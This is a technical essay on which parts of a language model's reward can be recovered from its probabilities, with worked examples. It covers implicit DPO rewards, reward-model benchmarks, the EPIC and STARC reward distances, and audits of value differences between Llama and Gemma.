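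An observer learns even less from two reference models than from two discount factors. In Example 1, a second reference model with probabilities (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) would lead to the policy (0.111, 0.444, 0.444). The hidden constant β log Z is 0.693 for the original reference model and 0.811 for the second. An observer can compute the difference between these constants, 0.118, but not the constants themselves, because adding 10 to all three rewards raises both by 10 and changes neither policy.

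A second value of β has the same limitation. With β = 0.5 the hidden constant is 0.852, and it too rises by 10. The split over tokens also remains undetermined in both cases. With equal discount factors, the end token still gives W₁ = W₂, but the equation for any other token becomes W(s′) = W(s′), which adds no restriction.

An environment in which the model first chooses which of two prompts to answer could reveal something about the offsets. The value of each prompt would affect that choice, so the prompts would no longer be isolated starting points.

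### Obtaining a suitable pair of models

Ordinary post-training does not produce pairs of models that differ only in their discount factor. The objective for whole responses has no discount factor, and neither does DPO, which is derived from it. To produce such a pair, a developer would have to run token-level reinforcement learning twice, with different discount factors but the same reward, reference model and β, and bring both runs close to their optimum. An outside auditor would need both models and the settings of both runs.

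Knowing the discount factors is essential. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors. They show that with the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the experts, or exactly one fits, up to a constant, but it may be the wrong one. The second case can occur in Example 3. Suppose an observer believes that the second model had γ = 0.8 when it had 0.5. The same calculation then gives V(A) = 0.456 and V(B) = −0.558. The reward for B appears to be 0.335 higher than the reward for stopping, and the reward for A 0.273 lower, although all three are equal. This false reward fits both sets of probabilities exactly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the data.

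Adding experts can narrow the possible discount factors. In experiments with more than two experts, Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward. However, their rewards depend only on the state, which restricts the possibilities more than a general token reward does.

The closer the two discount factors are, the more errors in G are amplified, because the formula for V₂ divides by γ₁ − γ₂. With discount factors of 1 and 0.999, an error of 0.01 in G becomes an error of 10 in the soft value. Training that stops short of the optimum would cause such errors. Cao and colleagues give a general measure of this sensitivity, the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the linear system.

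Moving the discount factors further apart reduces the error but weakens the training signal. With γ = 0.99, a score at the end of a 500-token response has less than 1% of its full weight at the first token, compared with about 61% for γ = 0.999. The second model would learn little about how its early tokens affect the final score.

A developer could also change the environment by cutting off the text at random. Stopping with probability 1 − γ after each token, with no reward or penalty afterwards, has the same effect on the objective as a discount factor of γ. This works only if the interruption itself doesn't affect the reward. If a judge dislikes broken-off sentences, for example, the reward also depends on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward learned in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever another environment's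 rules differ.

### Evidence that needs no second model

Economists usually avoid the need for a second agent by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang gives the example of Rust's study of bus engines, where that action is replacing the engine. Magnac and Thesmar proved that these rewards determine all the others, given the policy, the environment and the discount factor.

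For text, the end token could be the anchor. If its reward were always 0, its log ratio after a prefix s would be −V(s)/β, so one policy would determine every soft value, including the one at the prompt, and therefore the prompt offset. But when training gives the whole score at the end of the response, the end token is often the only token with a nonzero reward. Kang calls an anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true for one discount factor, but the three rewards for Example 2 show that different anchor values can fit the same policy and still predict different policies under another discount factor.

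Another way to make the reward identifiable is to limit its form. Rolland and colleagues tried this with a model of a company's investments, which has 400 states and includes productivity shocks that the company can't influence. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799, so two experts were not enough to identify a general reward. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales, they recovered it exactly. For rewards of this form, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a single policy determines the weights up to changes that amount to shaping, apart from events of probability zero. For text, the weights on features such as length and politeness could therefore be identified, provided the true reward contains nothing else.

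Human judgements can supply other missing information. Skalse and colleagues show that exact total scores determine the reward up to shaping that is zero at the start, so they fix the prompt offset but not the split over tokens. Comparisons between complete responses to different prompts leave the split over tokens and one constant shared by all prompts undetermined. If judges could also compare fragments, including a single step against no text, their choices would determine the reward of every step. These results assume unlimited data and a known pattern of random errors, such as the Bradley-Terry model. People also seem unlikely to give a meaningful answer when asked whether the word "the" is better than no text.

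The table starts from one optimal policy and its reference model, with token rewards and β unknown. Each row adds one kind of evidence or one assumption.

| Extra evidence | Freedom removed | Freedom left |
|---|---|---|
| Known β | Scale | Prompt offsets, split over tokens |
| A second reference model | None | Scale, prompt offsets, split over tokens |
| A second, unknown value of β | None, though the ratio of the two values becomes known | Scale, prompt offsets, split over tokens |
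| Absolute ratings of complete responses | Prompt offsets; also scale, if two responses to one prompt have different ratings | Split over tokens |
| Comparisons across prompts, with Bradley-Terry errors | Scale, differences between prompt offsets | One constant for all prompts, split over tokens |
| Reward only at the end | Split over tokens | Scale, prompt offsets |
| A second discount factor, both known | Split over tokens | Scale, prompt offsets |
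| End token always earns 0 | Prompt offsets, split over tokens | Scale |
| Comparisons of fragments, with Bradley-Terry errors | All three | None |

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out rewards that the other allows. A known β, a second discount factor and one absolute rating for each prompt would together determine every token reward. If the developers know that they gave the whole reward at the end, β and one rating per prompt are enough, and they do not need a second training run.

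## Comparing reward scores within and across prompts

A preference-trained model can both write text and grade it, because its implicit reward gives a score to any response. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers and to filter training data, and benchmarks rank models by how well they grade responses. Whether a use is sound depends on which scores it compares, because the prompt offset cancels only between responses to the same prompt.

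### How benchmarks score preference-trained models

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts about chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with two responses, one of which is better for a reason that people can check. For example, one response may be working code and the other the same code with a bug. The reward model scores each response separately, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%.

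For a model trained with DPO, Lambert and colleagues write the reward as β log (π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), then drop everything that the two responses share. With y_w as the better response and y_l as the worse one, the model wins if

log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] > log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

Adding the same number to both scores, or multiplying both by the same positive number, doesn't change which is higher, so the tester doesn't need to know the prompt offset or β. Averaging accuracy over a topic is also valid, because each comparison is made within one prompt before averaging.

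The tester does need the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a common fallback of setting π_ref(y|x) to 1 for every response when the reference model is missing. This changes the differences between scores, rather than shifting every score equally, because the real π_ref differs between responses. In Example 1, the policy gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability, 0.25, so the fallback scores them equally, although their implicit rewards differ by 0.693.

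DPO models did fairly well on the 2024 benchmark but did not lead it. Tülu 2 DPO, with 70 billion parameters, scored 76.1 overall, while the leading model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier called ArmoRM, scored 89.0. The gap was wider on older preference datasets, where Tülu 2 DPO scored 52.8 and ArmoRM scored 74.3.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original, and models score about 20 points lower on it. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. This is again a comparison within one prompt, so the offset and scale of the scores don't affect the result.

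The new benchmark also has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "brown" 0.5, the gap is 1.1 and the spread is 0.4, so the model passes. This test depends on the sizes of score differences, but it compares them within the same prompt, so it too is unaffected by offset and scale. Researchers still use the benchmark, though not always these prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits them because its judges have to name a single best response.

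Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order on each prompt leaves it the same, not just a change of offset or scale. Rewards of (0, 0.693, 1.386) and (0, 0.1, 5) rank the answers in Example 1 identically, but with β = 1 the optimal policy gives y₃ a probability of 0.50 under the first reward and 0.98 under the second. Accuracy should therefore be a better predictor of how well a reward model picks answers than of the result of training on its scores.

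Malik and colleagues found this pattern. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with benchmark scores. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning on 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies, and some high-scoring ones led to poor policies because they had been built from a different model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between scores on the original RewardBench and performance after training. The lost information about gap sizes probably explains only part of these results.

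### Which comparisons are valid

Suppose a developer trains one model with β = 1 on two prompts, the one in Example 1 and an easier one. The easier prompt has three good answers, whose rewards are the logarithms of 20, 20 and 30.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | y₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| | y₂ | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |
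| | y₃ | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Easy | z₁ | 0.50 | 2.996 | 0.444 | −0.118 |
| | z₂ | 0.25 | 2.996 | 0.222 | −0.118 |
| | z₃ | 0.25 | 3.401 | 0.333 | 0.288 |

Implicit rewards can rank the answers to one prompt, since they put each set of three in the right order. They can therefore also be used for best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and a scorer picks one. Subtracting a baseline computed from the same prompt is valid too. The training method PRIME does this when it compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others.

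A single implicit-reward threshold does not work across prompts. Every answer to the easy prompt has a higher true reward than any answer to the hard one, but a filter that keeps implicit rewards above 0.5 keeps only y₃, an answer to the hard prompt. Sorting prompt-and-answer pairs by implicit reward to choose the best ones for a new dataset also fails, because it puts y₃ first.

Averaging implicit rewards by topic doesn't make them comparable across prompts either. Over the policy's own answers, the average implicit reward is 0.173 on the hard prompt and 0.017 on the easy one, although the true averages are 0.866 and 3.131. Over the reference model's answers, the implicit averages are −0.173 and −0.016, so the easy prompt scores higher. As explained for DPO, these averages measure how far training moved the policy on each prompt. If the two prompts stood for medicine and law, a report that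 the model "values" its medical answers more would reflect only which model generated the answers.

Unlike reward levels, reward gaps between answers can be compared across prompts if training used the same β for all of them. The gap between the best and worst answers is 1.386 on the hard prompt and 0.405 on the easy one. A developer can therefore use the rewards to find the prompts where the choice of answer matters most, but not the prompts with the best answers.

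A separate reward model has the same problem if its developers trained it only on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The level of its scores on each prompt then comes from its starting weights and from how the network generalises. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of several classifiers and found that few distributions were centred on zero. To use one threshold for all prompts, developers need absolute ratings or comparisons between prompts.

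### Wrong differences and undetermined ones

Implicit reward models often rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause by comparing the two kinds when they start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score by applying one extra layer to the network's internal representation of the finished response, while the implicit model uses β log (π/π_ref).

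One suspected cause was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers, which may be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues show that it can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of the model's probability for an answer to the reference model's, so a correct answer can score well while remaining extremely improbable. They tested this with a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the implicit model could not produce a single correct route.

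They instead blame a reliance on specific words, and prove this for a simple case where every response is one token and training changes only the network's last layer. The implicit reward gap between two such responses depends only on their logits. Training on a pair changes only the output vectors of its two tokens, so the logits of tokens outside the training data stay the same. Any two unseen tokens therefore keep equal implicit rewards, and accuracy on them is exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can do better if the network represents an unseen token much like one seen in training that has a similar meaning.

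In a test with longer responses, explicit and implicit reward models learned from four phrases agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, with agreement always preferred. Both kinds of model ranked these phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below chance. Raising the probability of one phrase of agreement had evidently lowered the probability of others with the same meaning.

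Razin and colleagues then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two real datasets. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
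| | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward models did worse than the explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject did not. They did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so "poor" in the paper's title fits the first kind of test better than the second. Leaving out the reference model did not explain the gap.

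Non-identifiability causes none of these errors. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, and that sign is the same in every reward for which the policy is optimal. When an implicit reward model scores the wrong paraphrase higher, the probabilities of the policy and the reference model fully determine that ranking. The ranking agrees with a reward that the policy maximises, but not with the judgments of the people who labelled the data.

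Razin and colleagues also compare the size of reward gaps, which they divide by the standard deviation of the rewards on each dataset to remove arbitrary differences in scale. If this standard deviation covers all the responses in a dataset, it also depends on how the offsets differ between prompts. For example, if two prompts each have two responses, scored 0 and 1, the gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalised gap is 2. Adding 3 to both scores on the second prompt lowers the normalised gap to 0.63 without changing the policy. Their finding that explicit reward models have larger normalised gaps than implicit ones (1.014 against 0.813 on UltraFeedback) could therefore partly reflect different offsets. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before computing the standard deviation would rule this out.

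Zang and colleagues test robustness by computing a model's confidence in the better response of each pair, σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), before and after a change that should not matter. Five changes affect the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affect the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text. They report the average drop in confidence divided by its standard deviation, and a significance test that randomly flips the signs of the drops. Changing the prompt may change its offset, but this does not affect the comparison because the offset cancels when the two responses' rewards are subtracted.

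On chat data, confidence fell significantly under at least one change for 22 of the 26 reward models. The 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 DPO was one of the four exceptions, with no effect above 0.089. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the largest effect of any model, 0.906, when the responses were reformatted in Markdown. Its developers also used DPO, although the paper's table marks it with a different symbol. Its confidence also fell under the other four changes to the responses, but not under any of the changes to the prompt. These two models differ too much to support a conclusion about preference-trained models in general.

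Unlike accuracy, confidence also depends on the reward scale β. Suppose a change widens the log-ratio gap on one pair from 3 to 5 and narrows it on another from 1 to 0. Average confidence falls by 0.095 with β = 1 but rises by 0.012 with β = 0.1. The same two models would fail or pass depending on β, which their probabilities don't determine, so an audit of this kind should state the β it used and where that value came from.

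### Distances that ignore the undetermined parts

Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and raw scores include arbitrary offsets. A better comparison of two rewards keeps everything the probabilities determine and removes the rest. Researchers in reinforcement learning have built such measures by converting each reward to a standard form, a step called canonicalization, and then measuring the distance between the standard forms.

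Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC. It applies to a reward r(s,a,s′) that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Canonicalization replaces this reward with

r(s,a,s′) + E[ γ r(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γ r(S,A,S′) ],

where S and S′ are random states drawn from one fixed distribution and A is a random action. If someone adds shaping to r, the terms in Φ(s) and Φ(s′) cancel and the rest average to zero, so all rewards that differ only by shaping get the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores positive scale factors, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance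 limits how much reward is lost by optimising one reward in place of the other, provided the chosen transitions cover what the resulting policies do.

EPIC does not suit text well because its formula uses rewards for moving between randomly chosen states. Adding a token to a text leads to exactly one new text, so the reward for any other move has no meaning.

*STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) introduces a more general family of distances. The canonicalization step may be any linear operation that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping or by changes that never affect expected reward. One choice subtracts the value a fixed policy would achieve, which turns each reward into that policy's advantage and uses only transitions that can happen. The next step divides each result by a norm, a measure of overall size, and the last step measures the distance between the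 two normalized rewards.

STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case harm. If a change of policy doesn't lower the second reward, it can lower the first by at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the first reward's full range. Some such change always lowers the first reward by at least a smaller constant times the distance, on the same scale, so a large distance always indicates possible harm. The choice of STARC distance still matters in practice. In the experiments, results for a single canonicalization varied widely with the norm and the final distance.

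A standard form must be linear in the reward, which rules out token log ratios. In Example 2, doubling the reward changes the log ratio of B from −0.223 to −0.170 and that of e from 0.588 to 0.681, so the two sets of scores are not proportional. Subtracting the plain average reward of the reference model's completions meets the requirement. B then scores −0.458 and e scores 1.099, and both scores double when the reward doubles.

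### The simple form for whole responses

For complete responses, only the prompt offset and the scale are free, so the calculation is short. From each score, subtract the average score on that prompt, weighted by the reference model's probabilities:

c(x,y) = r(x,y) − Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) r(x,y′)

We then standardise the centred scores by dividing them all, across every prompt, by the same number N, the square root of the average of c² over prompts and reference responses. The distance between two rewards is half the root-mean-square difference between their standardised scores. This is again the EPIC distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards' centred scores.

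In Example 1, the policy for λ = 1 has implicit rewards of (−0.693, 0, 0.693), with an average of −0.173, so its centred scores are (−0.520, 0.173, 0.866). The policy for λ = 2 has log ratios of (−1.705, −0.318, 1.068), with an average of −0.665, so its centred scores are (−1.040, 0.347, 1.733), exactly twice as large. Dividing each set of centred scores by its norm, 0.575 or 1.149, gives (−0.905, 0.302, 1.508) both times, so the distance is zero. This means that the two policies could come from the same reward at different values of β, although they would still answer users differently.

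With real text, a researcher cannot average over all possible responses but can use a sample instead. If the researcher scores the same sampled responses with both models and subtracts each model's sample average from its scores, two policies that are exactly optimal for the same reward still have a distance of zero, however small the sample. Each prompt needs at least two different responses, because a single score minus itself is always zero.

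All prompts should share one norm because the probabilities determine the ratios of reward gaps between prompts, and separate norms would erase those ratios. If we treat Examples 1 and 2 as two equally common prompts and double every reward gap on Example 1 only, the new reward leads to a different policy on that prompt at the same β. The distance between the original and new rewards is zero with separate norms and 0.168 with a shared norm. Separate norms also inflate noise, because a prompt on which training changed almost nothing would count as much as one on which it changed a lot. Separate norms are appropriate only if β may have varied from prompt to prompt.

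The weights used to centre the scores also affect the result. Another distribution can replace π_ref as long as both rewards use the same one. If each policy's scores are instead centred on their average under that policy, the scores for λ = 1 and λ = 2 become (−0.866, −0.173, 0.520) and (−2.268, −0.882, 0.504). These are no longer proportional, which creates a false difference between the two rewards.

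When two rewards really differ, the distance between them depends on how the responses are weighted. Suppose a second reward for Example 2 agrees with the original on Ac, Ad and Be, but gives Bf the same reward as Be, 0.365 instead of −1.833. The distance is 0.868 with the reference model's weights, under which Bf has a probability of 0.25, and 0.723 with the policy's weights. It is zero in a sample that doesn't include Bf, which would happen about two times in three with ten responses drawn from the policy. A small distance is therefore evidence of agreement only on the kind of text that is weighted heavily.

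A stronger guarantee requires a limit on the largest disagreement. Suppose a developer trains on r′ when the intended reward is r, and reaches the optimal policy π′ instead of π. By the formula for J, the loss on a prompt is exactly β KL(π′ ‖ π). Hoeffding's lemma limits this loss to m²/(8β), where m is the difference between the largest and smallest values of r′ − r on the prompt. Lowering the reward of y₃ in Example 1 to 0.693 makes m equal to 0.693, which limits the loss to 0.060; the actual loss is 0.057. The offset does not affect m, but the scale does, so the bound applies to rewards in their original units and not to standardised scores.

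## Auditing a model's values from its probabilities

An audit of a model's values tries to establish what the model favours, for instance whether it prefers freedom to love, or polite text to insults. Implicit rewards are convenient for this because anyone who can run two models can compute them. However, each reward is a log ratio of the two models' probabilities, and an auditor usually wants to draw conclusions about only one model. The auditor may also know little about how the developers trained either model.

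### One-word answers from Llama and Gemma

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, began with ten explicit reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Six were based on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers wrote 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and examined how each model ranked possible answers.

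The words came from two dictionaries that psychologists use to analyse text. The Big Two dictionary lists words about agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). Christian and colleagues expanded its word stems into 963 words, including 162 nouns. (The main text says this first comparison used 263 words, but the appendix says it used the 162 nouns.) The other dictionary supplied 2,040 words about authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

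On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The reversal rules out the simple explanation that each model gives high scores to words that were common in its training data, because such a model would favour the same words on both kinds of prompt.

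The researchers then turned to the language models themselves and ranked 82 nouns by their probability under Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained versions (p < .001 for both). Finally, they treated the difference between two language models as a reward:

r(x,y) = c(x) + β log [π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

In the main example, π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama. The unknown offset c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it can't change how the words rank as answers to one prompt.

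Christian and colleagues use β in two opposite senses. In their formula for the trained model, β multiplies the reward and the KL penalty has weight 1/β. In the formula above, β is the KL coefficient. β is positive in both, so the ranking of words is the same under either reading, but the size of the rewards differs. Using a value of 0.1 from one formula in the other would make the rewards wrong by a factor of 100.

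### A score weighted by probability

Log ratios have a practical drawback. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. To keep such tokens from filling the top of the list, Christian and colleagues multiply the log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

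MWLR = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p).

This changes the order of words that both models might plausibly produce, as two examples show.

| Change in probability | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.303 | 0.013 |
| From 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.288 | 0.101 |

The first word has eight times the second's implicit reward but only an eighth of the second's weighted score. The weighted score measures how much a user would notice the difference between the models, but it no longer ranks words by implicit reward.

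Unlike the log ratio's ranking, the score also depends on the choice of prompt offset. In Example 1, the three weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Multiplying the implicit rewards by these weights puts y₃ first. Multiplying the equivalent rewards (−5, −4.307, −3.614) by the same weights gives −1.875, −1.077 and −1.355, which puts y₂ first. The score is well defined only because the formula always uses the log ratio with no offset added.

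Christian and colleagues tested eight candidate scores on a model with a known change. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and checked whether each score put those words at the top for nine new prompts. When the prompts had the same chat format as in training, four of the eight scores put all ten words at the top. Without that format, the mixture-weighted score tied for first with one that weights by q alone. The researchers chose the mixture because swapping the two models then only flips the sign of every score. The test suits a measure of behaviour because its target is the set of words the model now produces. It doesn't test whether the score recovers a reward, because the fine-tuning used example answers, not a reward.

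With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens that the models share, at 0.504. "Love" scored −0.386, and only a formatting mark for bold text scored lower. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. "Freedom" was among the highest in 17 of those pairings.

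A higher weighted score does not guarantee a higher implicit reward. Suppose the probability of "Love" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of "Freedom" from 0.01 to 0.001. "Freedom" has the higher weighted score, at −0.013 compared with −0.312, but the lower log ratio, at −2.303 compared with −0.693. The two rankings can disagree only when both probabilities rise or both fall, because the weight never changes the sign of the log ratio. In the three pairings for which Christian and colleagues list the top and bottom tokens, "Freedom" has a positive score and "Love" a negative one, so "Freedom" also has the higher implicit reward.

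The gap between the two words also grew with model size in almost every case. Greater confidence alone would produce this result, so it need not mean that larger models hold stronger values. For example, if Gemma gives "Love", "Freedom" and everything else probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Llama gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the gap in weighted scores is 0.62. Squaring and rescaling Gemma's probabilities sharpens its distribution without changing its ranking of answers, but the gap grows to 0.96.

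The scores are also for first tokens rather than complete answers. The top of the list includes "That", "Har" and "Lib", which are the beginnings of sentences or longer words. The bold mark's low score suggests that Gemma often starts its answer with it, and some of those answers may go on to say "Love". An auditor could avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the ways of writing the same answer, with and without formatting, before taking the log ratio.

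### A reward that no developer used

Neither Llama nor Gemma started from the other, so the Gemma-to-Llama reward is hypothetical. It is the reward a developer would need to turn Gemma into Llama under a KL penalty. The formula still applies because any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for its own implicit reward. Swapping the models reverses every sign, and "Love" moves from the bottom of the list to near the top.

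The result is also purely relative. If Llama answers "Love" with probability 0.3 and "Freedom" with 0.2, while Gemma's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05, the reward from Gemma to Llama strongly favours "Freedom", yet Llama still says "Love" more often. Similarly, explicit reward models based on Llama favour agency words more than those based on Gemma do, but still rank more communion words near the top. Of their ten highest-scoring tokens, an average of 3.67 were communion words and 2.33 were agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

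The log ratio between two finished models can be split into parts that have a clearer meaning. Let L and G be the probabilities of an answer under the instruction-tuned models, and L₀ and G₀ those under their pretrained versions. Then

log (L/G) = log (L/L₀) − log (G/G₀) + log (L₀/G₀).

The first two terms on the right are the implicit rewards of the two companies' post-training. The last is a difference between the pretrained models, which were trained to predict text without any reward for good answers. Since Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the pretrained models, this term probably accounts for much of the result. That supports their main conclusion that the differences begin in pretraining. An auditor who wants to know what Llama's post-training rewarded should instead use Llama's own pretrained version as the reference.

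The researchers also trained explicit reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. The gap became small only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others. This may be because ordinary preference data contain few comparisons between one-word answers, so the relative scores of "Love" and "Freedom" depend on how the network generalises, which in turn depends on its pretraining.

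### Inferring a reward from samples

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) work from text instead of probabilities. They compare a baseline model with an "expert", the same model after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In their main experiment, the expert's reward came from a program that detects toxic language. For each prompt, they sample one continuation of about 20 tokens from each model, and try to infer the reward from many such pairs.

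They assume that the reward of a text o is a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that a frozen language model computes from the text and θ is a list of unknown weights. The probability that the expert's text o⁺ beats the baseline's text o⁻ is

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(α [R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]),

with α fixed in advance. Before seeing any data, they give every weight a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' theorem then combines this prior with the data into a posterior, a distribution over all the rewards that remain plausible. They approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

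The audit has three stages. The researchers first compute the posterior. They then examine how far it can be trusted by adding the data in five rounds, watching the posterior narrow, and measuring its uncertainty on unusual texts. In an optional third stage, they train the baseline model on the average inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true reward.

No person compared the texts in a pair, so it may seem odd to use the Bradley-Terry model. In fact it is exactly right if the expert is the KL optimum for some reward r with the baseline as its reference model. Suppose a pair consists of texts a and b, one from each model. The odds that a is the expert's are

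π_E(a) π_B(b) / [π_E(b) π_B(a)] = exp( [r(a) − r(b)] / β ).

If the texts are y₃ and y₁ from Example 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for the judge in the Bradley-Terry model. The method thus estimates differences in log ratio by learning to tell which model wrote a text. An auditor who has both models could compute these differences directly, so the method is most useful when only text is available. (The match is also inexact here, because Bou and colleagues sampled with settings that discard unlikely tokens.)

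The main results for the two Llama models are below. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

| Task | Model | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC for single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.832 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.916 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

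The share of correctly ranked pairs doesn't measure the share of the reward recovered, because the policy and the reference model often write equally good texts, and sometimes the reference model writes the better one. In Example 1, if we draw one answer from each model, even the true reward ranks the policy's answer higher only 65.6% of the time, counting ties as half.

### Where the offset and the scale come from

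The prompt offset drops out of the likelihood because both texts in a pair answer the same prompt. The model also has no term for it, since it assumes that the reward R(o) depends only on the text produced. This assumption lets Bou and colleagues score single texts and apply one threshold across all prompts, which pairs alone would not justify. The assumption is true for toxicity, because the detector that supplied the reward also scored only the text produced. It is doubtful for helpfulness, since the same reply can help one user and be useless to another. The lower AUROC on helpfulness is consistent with this, though helpfulness is also harder to judge.

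The scale of the weights θ comes from α and the prior. Only the product αθ appears in the likelihood, so doubling α and halving every weight leaves the likelihood unchanged. Suppose there is one feature, it differs by 1 in every pair, and the expert's text has the higher value in 80% of them. The likelihood is then highest when αθ is about 1.386, which makes θ 1.386 if α is 1 and 0.693 if α is 2. If the expert's text had the higher value in every pair, the likelihood would keep rising as θ grew, and only the prior would keep the estimate of θ finite.

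Bou and colleagues present the narrowing of the posterior as a reduction in non-identifiability. They measure its width by the log-determinant of the covariance, which for their approximation is the sum of the log variances. On Llama-3.2-1B, this was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five, while pairwise accuracy hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). But exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both versions used all the data, the difference in width must come from the approximation. If the single round used less data, the difference shows that more data reduce estimation error, which is different from identification.

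The approximation can also hide ambiguity. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so that the data determine only the sum of their weights. With a prior variance of 1 and data that add 99 to the precision of each weight, the approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01. The exact posterior variance of each is 0.50, because one weight can be large if the other is small. An auditor relying on the approximation would wrongly conclude that both weights were known precisely.

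The posterior is more convincing as a warning about unusual inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected texts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity detector. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a standard measure of how far a text lies from the training data. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because both quantities are sums of squares of the text's features, with different weights.

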